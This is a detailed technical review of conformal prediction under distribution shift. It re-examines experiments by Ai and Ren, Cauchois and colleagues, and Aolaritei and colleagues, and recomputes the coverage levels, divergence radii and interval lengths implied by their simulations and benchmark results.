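Ai and Ren simulated a regression with 50 independent standard normal features. The outcome is a linear function of the features, with ten nonzero coefficients of 0.47, plus standard normal noise. In the test data, the mean of one feature is higher by η and the mean of another is lower by η, where η is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.8 for a low, medium or high shift. The noise distribution also changes, making errors of 1.86 or more 1.59 times as likely and smaller errors 0.96 times as likely. This change has a KL divergence of 0.01 at every input.

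Each run used 2,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Ai and Ren fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, to half of the training examples and used the other half for calibration. The score was |y − μ(x)|, and the target coverage was 90%. They compared five methods. For each of five assumed radii between 0.005 and 0.025, they averaged coverage and interval length over 100 runs with 1,000 test examples each.

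| Method | Shift in the inputs | Shift in the outcome given the input |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal | ignored | ignored |
| Weighted conformal | reweighting | ignored |
| Joint ball, from Cauchois and colleagues | KL ball around the joint distribution | the same ball |
| Weighted robust (WRCP) | reweighting | KL ball |
| Debiased weighted robust (D-WRCP) | reweighting and an outcome model | KL ball |

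The weighted robust method first trains a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. If the classifier gives an input probability p of being a test input, the odds p/(1 − p) estimate, up to a constant, how much more common such inputs are in the test data than in the training data. The method weights the calibration scores by these odds. The threshold is their weighted quantile at level β, where β now has to allow only for the shift in the outcome given the input. The method fits the classifier with one half of the test inputs, predicts for the other half, and then swaps the halves, which keeps the weights independent of the examples they are applied to.

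The debiased version is meant for data with many features, where the weights are hard to estimate. It also fits a model of the probability that the score falls below a threshold t, given the input. It averages this probability over the test inputs and adds a weighted correction for the model's errors on the calibration data. The threshold is the smallest t from which the resulting estimate stays at or above β. The estimate's error depends on the product of the errors in the weights and the probability model, so a good model of one can make up for a poor model of the other. However, with the simulation's 1,000 calibration examples and a radius of 0.01, the theorem behind this version guarantees no more than about 74% coverage, even if the weights are perfect.

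In the experiment, standard and weighted conformal prediction had coverage below the 90% target. The joint ball had coverage far above 90% and often returned infinite intervals. Both weighted robust methods had almost exactly 90% coverage at the true radius of 0.01 and stayed fairly close to the target at the other radii.

These results agree with the equation for β when the lasso is accurate. Under that equation, the standard set should cover 86.4% of the test examples, with an interval length of 3.3. As the assumed radius increases from 0.005 to 0.025, the weighted robust method's coverage should rise from 89.1% to 92.7% and its interval length from 3.6 to 4.0. The results therefore provide little evidence about larger conditional shifts, where the required level is much higher.

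### Why the joint ball gave infinite intervals

The two shifted features each add η²/2 to the radius of the joint ball, making it ρ + η². The next table shows the expected result at the true ρ of 0.01.

| η | Joint radius | Level β | Threshold among the 1,000 scores | Expected interval length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.949 | 951st | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.9970 | 999th | 6.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.99994 | none high enough | infinite |

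With 1,000 calibration examples, the critical radius is about 0.367. The high shift exceeds this radius at every assumed ρ, and a finite threshold would require about 17,000 calibration examples. The medium shift stays below the critical radius, but its threshold is the second or third largest of the 1,000 scores. If the radii had been exact, only the high shift would have produced infinite intervals.

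Ai and Ren used the weights of a random forest classifier to estimate the divergence of the inputs, so the radii in the experiment were not exact. At medium shift the true divergence is 0.25. The interval becomes infinite when the estimate exceeds about 0.34 to 0.36, depending on the assumed ρ, so the estimate would have to be at least 37% too high.

Sampling error alone is very unlikely to cause this. With the true weights, the average log weight over 1,000 test inputs has a standard deviation of 0.022, and the estimate would have to be more than four standard deviations too high. The forest's own errors could be much larger, and their direction depends on which points the weights are averaged over.

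Suppose first that the forest was fitted without the test inputs used in the average, and that the weights are scaled to average 1 under the calibration distribution P. The expected average log weight is then the true divergence minus the divergence of the true test distribution from the distribution implied by the weights. Errors in the weights therefore lower the estimate on average. At high shift, where the true divergence is 0.64, these errors could even make the intervals finite, because an estimate below 0.34 keeps the joint radius under the critical radius for every assumed ρ.

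Averaging over the points that trained the forest has the opposite effect. A fully grown tree classifies its own training points correctly, and each point is in the training sample of about 63% of the trees. Even if the other trees are right only half the time, the forest gives each point's own class a probability of about 82%. The average log odds of the test inputs are then about 1.5 even without any shift, and the joint ball would return infinite intervals in all three settings. A third option is to average over calibration inputs, weighted by their odds. This measures how far the implied distribution lies from P, so noise in the weights can push the estimate above the true value.

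Errors in the estimated divergence can thus explain infinite intervals at medium shift, but only if the calculation overestimates the divergence. Ai and Ren write that they plug in the estimated weights, which is consistent with all three calculations. Their code is public, so readers can check which one they used.

The plotted lengths should also be read with care, because each infinite interval counts as 17. With normal noise, the largest calibration error in the whole study should be about 5, so finite intervals could hardly be longer than 10. At medium shift, a plotted average of 11.7 would mean roughly half the runs gave infinite intervals. If each infinite interval had counted as 10 instead, the same runs would have averaged 8.2.

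At high shift, the plug-in version of the joint method, which doesn't add an infinite score, would have used the largest calibration error. Its intervals would have been about 6.9 long and would have covered about 99.8% of the test examples. The infinite intervals protect against other distributions in the ball, none of which occurred in the experiment.

### The conditional shift is the least favourable one

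The change in the noise is almost exactly the worst shift in its KL ball. For a 90% target and a radius of 0.01, the equation for β gives a permitted miss rate of 6.29%, which is the probability that standard normal noise exceeds 1.86 in absolute value. The worst shift multiplies the probability of covered outcomes by 0.9/0.9371 = 0.960 and the probability of misses by 0.1/0.0629 = 1.59. The design uses 1.86, 0.960 and 1.59 as its three constants.

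The theory therefore predicts near-exact coverage at the true radius for any working implementation. Observing it confirms that the level β is no higher than this ball requires, but does not show how conservative the method is for ordinary shifts, which rarely put all their extra probability just beyond the threshold.

The next table shows that comparison for four changes in the noise, each with a KL divergence of 0.01. The robust half-width is 1.86 in all four cases, assuming ample calibration data and an accurate model.

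| Change in the noise | Coverage of the robust set | Half-width that gives exactly 90% | Excess width |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planted shift | 90.0% | 1.86 | none |
| Standard deviation rises by 10% | 90.9% | 1.81 | 3% |
| Mean moves by 0.14 | 93.4% | 1.66 | 12% |
| Standard deviation falls by 10% | 96.1% | 1.48 | 25% |

A general increase in the noise is close to the worst case at this radius, so the robust set is only slightly wider than it needs to be. Under the other two changes, it is clearly too wide. The difference grows with the radius. At a KL divergence of 0.1, the robust set covers about 93% if the standard deviation has risen and about 97% if the mean has moved.

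The planted shift also suits the weighted method because it is the same at every input. The coverage theorem of Ai and Ren requires the divergence of the outcome given the input to be at most ρ at almost every input. For the joint ball, only the average of this divergence over the inputs matters. If the outcome distribution changes for one tenth of the test inputs, with a divergence of 0.1 there and none elsewhere, the joint radius rises by 0.01, whereas the weighted method needs ρ = 0.1 and a level of 98.3%. The joint ball then gives the smaller set if the distribution of the inputs has hardly changed.

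### Inputs that move without changing the errors

The noise in this simulation does not depend on the features, and the lasso estimates each coefficient to within a few hundredths, so moving two features by less than one standard deviation hardly changes the distribution of the scores. The divergence between the score distributions is about 0.01 at low, medium and high shift. A ball of that radius around the score distribution would give an interval of length 3.7 in all three settings, the same as the weighted robust method at the true radius. The joint ball's intervals are longer because its radius measures the shift in the full data instead of the scores.

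Reweighting corrects nothing here either, and it makes the threshold less stable. At high shift, the 1,000 calibration scores with their true weights are about as informative as 280 unweighted ones. About one test input in 1,200 would have a weight so large that its interval is infinite. The simulation shows that the weighted method avoids the larger intervals that the joint ball produces, but a user who ignored the inputs and set ρ to 0.01 would have done as well.

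In other designs, shifting the inputs affects coverage. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses a single input between 0 and 4, equal to the outcome's standard deviation, and shifts the test inputs towards higher values, where outcomes are noisier. With 200 calibration examples, a 90% coverage target and 10,000 trials, two rules that ignored the shift missed 14.4% and 13.3% of outcomes on average, with intervals of length 9.35 and 9.67. A weighted rule missed 9.5% with a length of 10.98, so some of the extra width was needed to reach the target.

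The same experiment separates how much wider the intervals become from estimating the weights and from adding the protection. The paper's own rule is designed to meet a stricter goal, keeping the miss rate below 10% in 95% of calibration samples. Its intervals averaged 13.09 with the true weights and 13.41 with estimated ones, an increase of 2.4%. Running Ai and Ren's design once with the true joint radius and once with the forest's estimate would show directly how many infinite intervals come from estimation error.

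Weights are easy to estimate when there is only one input. In *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026), one of 100 normal features shifts, and the outcome depends on that feature through the exponential of its square. With 600 examples, standard conformal prediction lost more coverage as the shift grew. Weighted conformal prediction was less affected, but its coverage varied much more between runs. Capping the weights removed much of this variation.

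### A score that becomes more and more wrong

In a 2020 synthetic experiment, Cauchois and colleagues tested the effect of using a wrong model for the score. The data have ten standard normal features, and the outcome is x·θ₀ plus standard normal noise, where θ₀ is a unit vector. The score is the squared error of the prediction x·θₜ. The vector θₜ equals θ₀ at t = 0 and turns away from it as t rises. At t = 1 it is perpendicular to θ₀, and the predictions are useless. In the test data, the first feature has mean 2 instead of 0. Each of the 20 runs used 5,000 calibration and 5,000 test examples, with a target coverage of 95%.

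The chi-squared radius comes from a procedure that searches the calibration data for subgroups with poor coverage. Here the subgroups are slabs of inputs along 5,000 random directions, each containing at least a third of the data. The procedure picks the smallest radius for which coverage in the worst slab reaches 95% along 95% of the directions.

With the correct model, the robust sets were only slightly larger than the standard ones. Both grew as t rose, but the standard sets lost much of their coverage, while the robust sets kept proper coverage over a fairly wide range of t. The robust sets also had higher coverage than standard sets of the same size.

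At t = 0, the sets are slightly larger than the standard ones because of sampling error. The errors of a correct model do not depend on the inputs, so every slab has a true coverage of 95%. In a slab with a third of the 5,000 examples, the observed coverage typically differs from this by about half a percentage point, and a search over many slabs finds those where it is low by chance. With unlimited data, the procedure would return a radius of zero and the standard set.

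The radius is also largely unrelated to the divergence of the test distribution. Moving one feature by two standard deviations gives a chi-squared divergence of 26.8 and a KL divergence of 2. For a 95% target and 5,000 calibration examples, the critical radii are 6.2 and 0.23, so a ball large enough to contain this shift would have produced the trivial set under either divergence. The coverage in the experiment is therefore good because this shift changes the scores much less than it changes the inputs, not because of the theorem about the ball.

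The effect of the shift on the scores depends on the angle between the first feature and the vectors θ₀ and θ₁, which the description of the experiment does not specify. If the outcome depends only on the first feature, then at t = 1 the error has variance 3 and its mean moves from 0 to 2. The standard interval is 6.8 long, compared with 3.9 for a correct model, and its coverage falls to 79%. An interval of length 9.7 would restore 95% coverage. That length corresponds to a level of 99.5% and a chi-squared radius of 0.20, which is less than a hundredth of the divergence of the inputs.

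In this setup the procedure would not find that radius. The third of the data farthest out in any direction has a mean of only 1.1 in that direction, while the test data have a mean of 2 in the harmful direction, which most random directions in ten dimensions miss. With unlimited data, the procedure would widen the intervals by about 5% and raise coverage to about 82%. If the first feature is barely related to θ₀ and θ₁, the standard set loses only a few points of coverage and a small correction is almost enough. The small increase in size therefore applies only to shifts no more harmful than the subgroups the procedure examined.

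### Tilted regression datasets

Cauchois and colleagues also returned to the nine regression datasets, from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), on which mild reweighting had broken the standard guarantee. They kept the same random forests, 50 splits and 95% target, and weighted each test example in proportion to exp(a·z), where z is its position along the main direction of variation and a ranges from −0.64 to 0.64. This time they used the fixed chi-squared radius of 0.01, which requires calibrating at a level of 97.3%.

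Average coverage was above 95% on five datasets where the standard set had failed. For each dataset, the table lists the reported divergence and the coverage that the theory guarantees at a level of 97.3% with ample calibration data.

| Dataset | Chi-squared divergence of the tilt | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Delta ailerons | 0.02 | 94.1% |
| Abalone | 0.03 | 93.3% |
| Kinematics | 0.04 | 92.7% |
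| Puma | 0.05 | 92.2% |
| Airfoil | 3.65 | 53% |

All five divergences exceed the assumed radius, so the theory guarantees less than 95% coverage in every row. If the figures follow the (t − 1)² convention, which the paper uses elsewhere, the first four guarantees are 1 to 1.5 points higher, but none exceeds 95%. The clearest case is Airfoil, whose divergence is 365 times the radius, although Cauchois and colleagues describe it as roughly in the expected range. The tilt evidently moved probability to inputs on which the forest was not much worse than usual.

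The other four datasets had higher divergences than most of these. Coverage held on the ailerons data, but the robust set did not reliably restore it on the banking data or the Boston and California house-price data. The results were similar for KL.

The experiment's results include coverage but not interval lengths, so the increase in length has to be calculated. Raising the level from 95% to 97.3% widens the interval by 13% for normal errors, 20% for Laplace errors and 27% for Student t errors with three degrees of freedom. A fixed radius of 0.01 therefore widens intervals only modestly for most models, and on these data it often gave more protection than the theory guarantees.

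### What a known shift can test

A simulation draws from only one of the infinitely many distributions that a guarantee over a ball covers. This matters less for f-divergences because the least favourable distribution is known. An experimenter can draw from it, as Ai and Ren did for the noise, and check whether the level is right. Their design is precise enough for this check, because the average coverage over 100 runs has a standard error of about 0.15 percentage points.

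The same design measures the joint ball's share of infinite intervals much less precisely. All intervals in a run depend on one threshold, so the effective sample size is 100, the number of runs, and the share has a standard error of up to five percentage points.

The divergence of a shift can be unknown even when the experimenter constructs the shift. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* compares its method with the chi-squared ball on constructed shifts of ImageNet and of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Both methods reached the target coverage over 30 random splits. Their sets were similar in size on ImageNet, but the chi-squared sets were significantly larger on MNIST. According to the paper, it is unclear whether a chi-squared ball contains such a shift, and the ball's radius has to be tuned by trial. A comparison of set sizes therefore depends partly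 on how well each radius was tuned.

The designer of a simulation also chooses the tail of the errors, which affects how much the intervals widen. At medium shift, the joint ball in Ai and Ren's simulation makes the interval 1.8 times as wide as the standard one, but the factor would be 3.8 under Student t noise with three degrees of freedom. Finding out which factor applies to a given model, and how large a divergence its users should expect, requires data whose shift nobody designed.

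## Set sizes on data with natural shifts

Machine-learning benchmarks are one source of unplanned shifts. Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar suspected that models had adapted to test images that researchers had reused for years, so they collected new ones for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They followed the original protocols closely, but classifiers still made clearly more errors on the new images. Cauchois and colleagues used these new test sets, and a similar extension of MNIST, to compare robust and standard prediction sets under a shift of unknown size.

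### Old benchmarks with new test images

For each benchmark, they trained a ResNet-50 on 70% of the original data and calibrated on the other 30%, using the score −log p and a chi-squared ball. The new data were 2,000 photographs from CIFAR-10.1, 50,000 digits from QMNIST and 10,000 photographs from ImageNetV2. The target coverage was 95% for the first two and 90% for ImageNet. They used 20 random splits of each dataset.

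The radius was chosen in three ways. The first, also used in the synthetic experiment, searches along many random directions for subgroups with poor coverage. The other two look for a single direction with poor coverage, one by regressing the scores on the inputs and the other by training a classifier to separate the higher half of the scores from the lower half.

The standard sets fell short of their target coverage on all three benchmarks. They covered about 88% on CIFAR-10.1 and about 80% on ImageNetV2, and the shortfall on QMNIST was smaller. The robust sets covered more with every method of choosing the radius, and the random search came close to the target without going far above it. Cauchois and colleagues describe the robust sets as not substantially larger than the standard ones. They plot the sizes but report no means, so working out how much larger the robust sets are takes some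 calculation.

The drop in coverage gives a lower bound on the shift, because the two-outcome expression gives the smallest divergence that can cause that drop. The drop also suggests how high the level had to be.

| | CIFAR-10.1 | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target coverage | 95% | 90% |
| Coverage of the standard set | about 88% | about 80% |
| Increase in the miss rate | 2.4 times | 2 times |
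| Smallest possible KL divergence | 0.038 | 0.044 |
| Smallest possible chi-squared divergence | 0.052 | 0.056 |
| Level needed if misses increase by the same factor at higher thresholds | 97.9% | 95.0% |
| Level for a chi-squared ball of the smallest possible radius | 98.7% | 96.3% |

Since the random search came close to both targets, its levels were probably near 97.9% and 95%. Those levels correspond to chi-squared radii of 0.021 and 0.026, about half the smallest divergence that the shifts can have. If the levels were near those values, the new distributions lay outside the balls, and the theorem guaranteed at most 93.3% coverage on CIFAR-10.1 and 87.7% on ImageNetV2. The sets had higher coverage than that because the real shifts reduced it less than the worst-case shifts would have.

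The CIFAR-10.1 result is also less precise than one would expect from 20 splits, because every split uses the same 2,000 test images. Even if coverage on those images were exactly 95%, it would have an uncertainty of about one percentage point in either direction.

### What a point of coverage costs in labels

Cauchois and colleagues find the small increase in size somewhat surprising for ImageNet, which has many classes, but the number of classes matters less than it seems. Suppose the model's probabilities are correct, so that labels with a predicted probability of 0.1 are true one time in ten. Including such labels then means adding ten labels for each true one, so each percentage point of coverage gained adds 0.1 labels per image, whether there are ten classes or a thousand.

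If the standard set includes labels down to a probability of 0.2 and the robust set includes labels down to 0.05, raising coverage by five points adds between 0.25 and 1 label per image. Each extra point of coverage adds many labels only when the threshold reaches very improbable ones. If an accurate model needs a coverage level of 95% for robustness, its robust sets may therefore be only slightly larger than its standard ones.

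Other ImageNet results show a larger increase in set size. When Huang and colleagues raised the coverage level from 90% to 95% with the RAPS score, only about one in a hundred of the added labels was the true one. The score −log p should add fewer labels if the probabilities are accurate, but "not substantially larger" could still describe an increase of several labels if the increase is judged relative to the number of classes.

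The number of classes is unclear. Cauchois and colleagues describe their ImageNetV2 data as 10,000 images from 200 classes, but the published test set has ten images for each of 1,000 classes.

MNIST is a weak test of how much robustness enlarges prediction sets. A ResNet-50 normally classifies more than 99% of the digits correctly. Standard sets at the 95% level must miss 5% of the calibration digits, so for at least four fifths of those misses the true label is the model's top prediction. If the top prediction scores above the threshold, so does every other label, and the set is empty. Standard sets therefore average fewer than one label, and robust sets are larger mainly because fewer of them are empty. Always reporting the top prediction would give about 99% coverage on the original digits with exactly one label each.

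### Why the radius stayed small

Cauchois and colleagues' robust sets remained useful on photographs, but the same construction often returned infinite intervals in Ai and Ren's simulation. The findings are compatible because Ai and Ren's radius included the full divergence between the input distributions, while Cauchois and colleagues derived theirs from coverage in subgroups of the calibration data.

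Let δ be the smallest share of the data that a subgroup in the search may contain. If the overall miss rate is u, the miss rate in a subgroup is at most u/δ, which happens when the smallest allowed subgroup contains all the misses. A level of 1 − αδ is therefore always enough to give every subgroup coverage of at least 1 − α.

The synthetic experiment used a δ of one third, so the level cannot exceed 98.3% for a 95% target or 96.7% for a 90% target. The corresponding radii are 0.034 and 0.069 for chi-squared divergence, and 0.022 and 0.046 for KL divergence. None of these limits depends on the number of pixels or features.

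With at least 15,000 calibration images from CIFAR-10, about 250 scores lie above the 98.3% quantile, so the threshold is finite and stable. The divergence between two full distributions of photographs could be enormous or infinite, and using it as the radius would have made every prediction set include all the labels.

The limit also restricts how large a shift the sets can protect against. With δ at one third, the largest chi-squared radius that the search can return for a 95% target is 0.034. The shift to CIFAR-10.1 has a divergence of at least 0.052, so the search cannot return a ball that contains it, however much calibration data is used. A user who expects a harsher shift has to allow smaller subgroups, which raises the limit on the level but makes the coverage in each subgroup harder to estimate.

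The search also assumes that differences within the old data resemble the differences between old and new data. The theory behind it concerns subgroups defined by the inputs, where the relation between input and label stays the same. The way researchers collected the new photographs doesn't ensure this. Results on three benchmarks are some evidence that the assumption can be good enough, but all three involve image classification with the same network architecture.

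### A robust set is a standard set at a higher level

A robust set for a 90% target and a level of 95% contains the same labels as a standard set with a 95% target, if both use the same scores, calibration data and rounding rule. Conversely, Cauchois and colleagues prove that when all calibration scores are distinct, every threshold their search can choose corresponds to some radius. A user can therefore report either the threshold or the radius.

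The image experiments therefore compare two ways of choosing a calibration level. On ImageNetV2, a standard set calibrated at the level the search selected would have had the same coverage as the robust set and the same size on every image. No experiment can show that a robust set is smaller than a standard set at the same level.

With the divergence argument, a user who needs 95% coverage and calibrates at 97.5% to be safe can calculate how large a shift that margin covers. The equation for β gives a KL radius of 0.010. Whether that radius is realistic for a particular hospital or market is an empirical question.

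### Forecasts during the pandemic

Cauchois and colleagues tested simply raising the coverage level in an experiment on COVID-19 data from 3,140 US counties. The outcome was the fraction of people testing positive in each county over 34 weeks ending in August 2021. The predictors were recent averages of case numbers, doctor visits for COVID-like symptoms, and reports of such symptoms in a Facebook survey.

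The experiment used three-week blocks, with the first week for fitting a logistic model, the second for calibration and the third for testing. The target coverage was 90%, and the ball was defined by KL divergence. One estimate of the radius came from the regression method, and another came from a nonparametric estimator of the divergence between the first and second weeks. The comparison was standard conformal prediction at 90% and at 95%.

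The standard sets at 90% fell short of the target coverage, and both robust versions reached it. The standard sets at 95% also had roughly the right coverage, but their intervals were slightly longer than those of most other methods. Cauchois and colleagues judged that the nonparametric estimator best balanced coverage and length.

For a 90% target, a level of 95% is equivalent to a KL radius of 0.021. Since the intervals at 95% were longer than most of the others, the estimated radii were probably below 0.021 in most weeks. This fits a problem with only three predictors, which limits how much the data can differ from one week to the next. The nonparametric estimate measures a divergence between distributions, as Ai and Ren's radius does, and here it didn't make the intervals excessively long.

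The advantage over the fixed 95% level was small, and the 3,140 counties are not independent tests of it. All counties experience the same national changes in a given week, and the 34 weeks contain only 11 complete blocks, so the experiment compares the methods on about 11 related shifts.

A separate set of maps shows the robust intervals for 16 April 2021, when cases in Michigan had suddenly increased. These intervals generally contained the true values in Michigan and across the country. The maps do not include the standard intervals for that day, so it is unclear how much of this coverage came from the robust correction.

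### Students, incomes and headlines

Ai and Ren used three datasets to compare the five methods from their simulation, with a KL ball and a target coverage of 80%. Each comparison used 100 random splits and radii up to 0.04.

The first dataset comes from the National Study of Learning Mindsets, which tested whether teaching students that ability can grow improves their results. A data challenge had turned the study into an observational dataset with 3,384 students who received the intervention and 7,007 who did not. The task was to predict how the untreated students would have done with the intervention. Nobody can observe that outcome, so Ai and Ren generated outcomes from a fitted model. The shift is only partly natural because they also hid two of the ten features from the prediction methods, which created a shift in the outcome given the remaining features.

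The second dataset comes from the American Community Survey and has no simulated outcomes. The task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with calibration data from New York and test data from South Dakota. Each run sampled 2,000 people from each state, with nine features per person that became 76 once the categorical ones were encoded.

The third dataset concerns a misinformation experiment in which some participants were prompted to think about accuracy. The task was to predict how willing a participant was to share headlines about COVID-19. The calibration data came from 811 participants in the original study, and the test data from 1,583 participants in a replication.

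In all three cases, standard and weighted conformal prediction covered less than the 80% target, and the joint ball covered much more. The two weighted robust methods stayed close to the target over a wide range of radii, with much smaller sets than the joint ball. Ai and Ren plot the lengths and set sizes against the radius but do not list the values.

The equation for β predicts how the weighted robust intervals grow. The next table compares them with weighted conformal intervals at 80%, with ample calibration data and two kinds of noise.

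| Radius ρ | Level β | Relative length, Gaussian residuals | Relative length, Laplace residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 83.8% | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| 0.01 | 85.2% | 1.13 | 1.19 |
| 0.02 | 87.2% | 1.19 | 1.27 |
| 0.04 | 89.6% | 1.27 | 1.41 |

The entire range of radii in the study thus corresponds to levels below 90%. Because this range is narrow, "approximate coverage for a wide range" of radii is less surprising. After reweighting for the inputs, raising the level by less than ten percentage points was enough to bring coverage to about 80% on all three datasets.

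### Where the joint ball stopped being useful

The joint ball also has to cover the shift in the inputs. At ρ = 0.02, an input divergence of 0.1 raises the level it requires from 87.2% to 94.3%, and a divergence of 0.25 raises it to 97.7%. With Gaussian residuals, these two levels make the interval 1.5 and 1.8 times as long as a standard 80% interval.

The sample size determines the critical KL radius, at which the interval becomes infinite. The table gives this radius for each dataset, assuming half of the original sample was available for calibration, as in Ai and Ren's simulation.

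| Dataset | Calibration examples | Critical KL radius, 80% target |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Mindsets | 1,692 | 0.99 |
| Income, New York to South Dakota | 1,000 | 0.88 |
| COVID headlines | about 405 | 0.70 |

Some intervals on the headline data were infinite, and Ai and Ren counted each one as 2 in their plots. Because ρ was at most 0.04, the estimated divergence of the inputs must have exceeded about 0.66 in those runs. The estimate came from a random forest trained on a few hundred participants, so the forest's errors may account for part of this value, as in the simulation.

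Ratings have a minimum and a maximum, so one could instead clip every interval to the rating scale. The average length would then show how close the joint ball's intervals came to covering the whole scale.

In the income data, a set can contain at most two labels. A set with both is trivial, and if no set is empty, the average size minus one is the fraction of sets that are trivial. Suppose, for illustration, that the model's first choice is right for 75% of people in South Dakota. Adding the second label for a random 20% of people would raise coverage to 80%, with an average of 1.2 labels. A good score would add it for the uncertain cases first and reach the same coverage with a smaller average. An average well above 1.2 would then be larger than this shift requires.

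### Comparing methods at equal coverage

Plotting interval length against the radius favours methods that calibrate at a lower level for the same radius. At ρ = 0.02, the weighted robust method calibrates at 87.2%, while the joint ball may calibrate at 98%. The joint ball's intervals are longer mainly because of this higher level, so the plot does not show whether the construction itself is inefficient.

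Plotting length against achieved coverage would separate the two questions. Without weights, the joint ball and standard conformal prediction lie on a single curve, because each joint set is a standard set at a higher level. The weighted methods lie on another curve. If the weighted methods give shorter intervals at 80% coverage, reweighting helps on that dataset. If the curves coincide, a user could do equally well by calibrating a standard set at perhaps 85% or 90%. The averages that Ai and Ren plot are enough to draw the curve for their method, but they show standard conformal prediction only at its 80% level.

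A simple rule for such a comparison is to halve the allowed error rate. This requires no estimate of the shift and guarantees the target coverage whenever no event becomes more than twice as likely. On ImageNetV2, the rule raises a 90% target to a 95% level, which would restore 90% coverage if the miss rate also doubles at higher thresholds. On CIFAR-10.1, it would give about 94% coverage instead of 95%, under a similar assumption. For an 80% target, the level is 90%, which corresponds to a KL radius of 0.044, just above the largest radius that Ai and Ren tried.

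A method that estimates the radius should at least give smaller sets than this rule at the same coverage, or adapt when the shift is much milder or harsher. Of these experiments, only the pandemic forecasts include the rule, and there the best estimated radius gave slightly shorter intervals than the rule did.

Labelled data from the new population would give more direct evidence for choosing the radius. Ai and Ren suggest using a small labelled sample to estimate an upper bound on ρ, or computing sets for several radii and letting the user choose. But with 100 labelled examples, a user could calibrate a standard set on the new population. That set has a 90% guarantee without any radius, although its coverage varies between calibration samples with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. A divergence ball is most useful before such labels exist, when the only evidence about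 the radius comes from earlier shifts and the unlabelled inputs.

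## Other robust methods and the value of large sets in use

An f-divergence ball contains every distribution within its radius, including many that a user would never expect to encounter. A narrower description of the shift excludes some of these and can therefore lower the threshold, but the user has to assume more about how the distribution will change.

### Small movements and rare jumps

*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift with two numbers, ε and ρ. Every score may move by up to ε, and a share ρ of the scores may move anywhere. For example, a camera's images may become slightly noisier, which changes every score a little, while a few percent of the photographs get a wrong label, which changes their scores a lot.

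The Lévy–Prokhorov distance at scale ε pairs draws from P with draws from Q so that as few pairs as possible are more than ε apart. The distance is the share of pairs that remain more than ε apart, and the ball contains every Q for which this share is at most ρ. The worst-case quantile at level 1 − α is then

(calibration quantile at level 1 − α + ρ) + ε.

The least favourable shift raises all scores by ε, then moves a share ρ of them from just below the worst-case quantile up to it. When ε = 0, the ball is the total variation ball, and the prediction set becomes trivial once ρ reaches α.

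The tail of the scores matters less here than in a KL ball of substantial radius. With a 90% target, ρ = 0.05 and ε = 0.5, the method takes the 95% quantile of the scores and adds a fixed margin of 0.5. The half-width is 1.96 + 0.5 = 2.46 for standard Gaussian residuals and 3.18 + 0.5 = 3.68 for Student t residuals with three degrees of freedom.

To use this ball, the user must know how far the scores can move. If the inputs move by at most u, and the score changes by at most k per unit of movement, then ε = ku is enough. For a neural network, however, a k that holds everywhere can be far larger than the score's typical change per unit of movement.

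With the score −log p, adding ε to the threshold divides the minimum probability a label needs for inclusion by e^ε, which is about 7.4 for ε = 2. The next table shows the ten-class example for three pairs of values, with an accurate and a weak model and again a 90% target.

| ρ | ε | Accurate model: ρ alone | Accurate model: ρ and ε | Weak model: ρ alone | Weak model: ρ and ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
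| 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.025 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

The accurate model's four labels in the last row are the same four that a KL ball of radius 0.1 would give.

### Digits, photographs and camera traps

The three pairs in the table come from Aolaritei and colleagues' experiments on MNIST and ImageNet. They added uniform noise between −u and u to every pixel of the test images and replaced a share p of the test labels with a neighbouring label. They set ρ = p and ε = 2u. They chose the factor 2, which is not a proven bound on how fast the score changes, because the provable constant was too loose and 2 was enough for valid coverage in all their tests.

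The next table compares the results with those of standard conformal prediction and of the chi-squared ball with its hand-tuned radius, all with a coverage target of 90%. It also includes the test on iWildCam.

| Data | Standard set | Chi-squared ball | Lévy–Prokhorov ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | coverage falls as the shift grows | valid coverage, significantly larger sets | valid coverage, smaller sets |
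| ImageNet | coverage falls as the shift grows | valid coverage, similar size | valid coverage, similar size |
| iWildCam | coverage below 90% | not tested | 90% coverage with about 7 of 182 labels |

The MNIST result can't show that the narrower ball is more efficient, because the methods differ only in the threshold they choose for the same score. Wherever the chi-squared sets were larger, they covered at least as many test labels. The tuning had stopped at a higher threshold than the target required.

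Aolaritei and colleagues explain that coverage is so sensitive to the chi-squared radius that it is hard to find a radius that gives the smallest valid set. This sensitivity is expected on MNIST, where a good classifier gives almost all digits a score near zero and its few mistakes a high one, so a small change in the level can move the threshold a long way. A fixed margin of ε is easier to control.

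The main advantage of the Lévy–Prokhorov ball is therefore that its radius is easier to choose. The experimenters knew p and u and could convert them directly into ρ and ε, but they could not have derived a chi-squared radius from the description of the noise.

Measuring the radius instead of tuning it would not have improved the results for the chi-squared ball. Suppose that 5% of labels become wrong, and that their scores are all so high that only one calibration example in a thousand exceeds them. The chi-squared divergence is then at least 1.25, which requires a level of 99.6%. Total variation requires 95%, and 94.7% would be enough if the wrong labels were the only change.

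The iWildCam data are animal photographs from camera traps, and the shift in them is natural. The calibration images come from the same cameras as the training images, but the test images come from others, with different backgrounds, lighting and animals. Aolaritei and colleagues computed coverage and set size for ε between 0 and 2 and ρ between 0 and 0.02. Many combinations gave 90% coverage, all with sets of roughly seven labels.

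The sizes agree because these combinations give nearly the same threshold. A chi-squared or KL ball that gave that threshold would also return about seven labels. Finding the right combination required the labels of the test images, and Aolaritei and colleagues leave estimating ε and ρ without such labels to future work.

Other methods use unlabelled photographs from the new cameras. In each of 30 trials, *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* draws 20 camera locations from the training data and 20 from the shifted test data. It uses half of the new photographs without their labels and the other half for evaluation. Split conformal prediction also had significantly too little coverage on average in this test. Reweighting can correct such a shortfall if the relation between image and label is unchanged.

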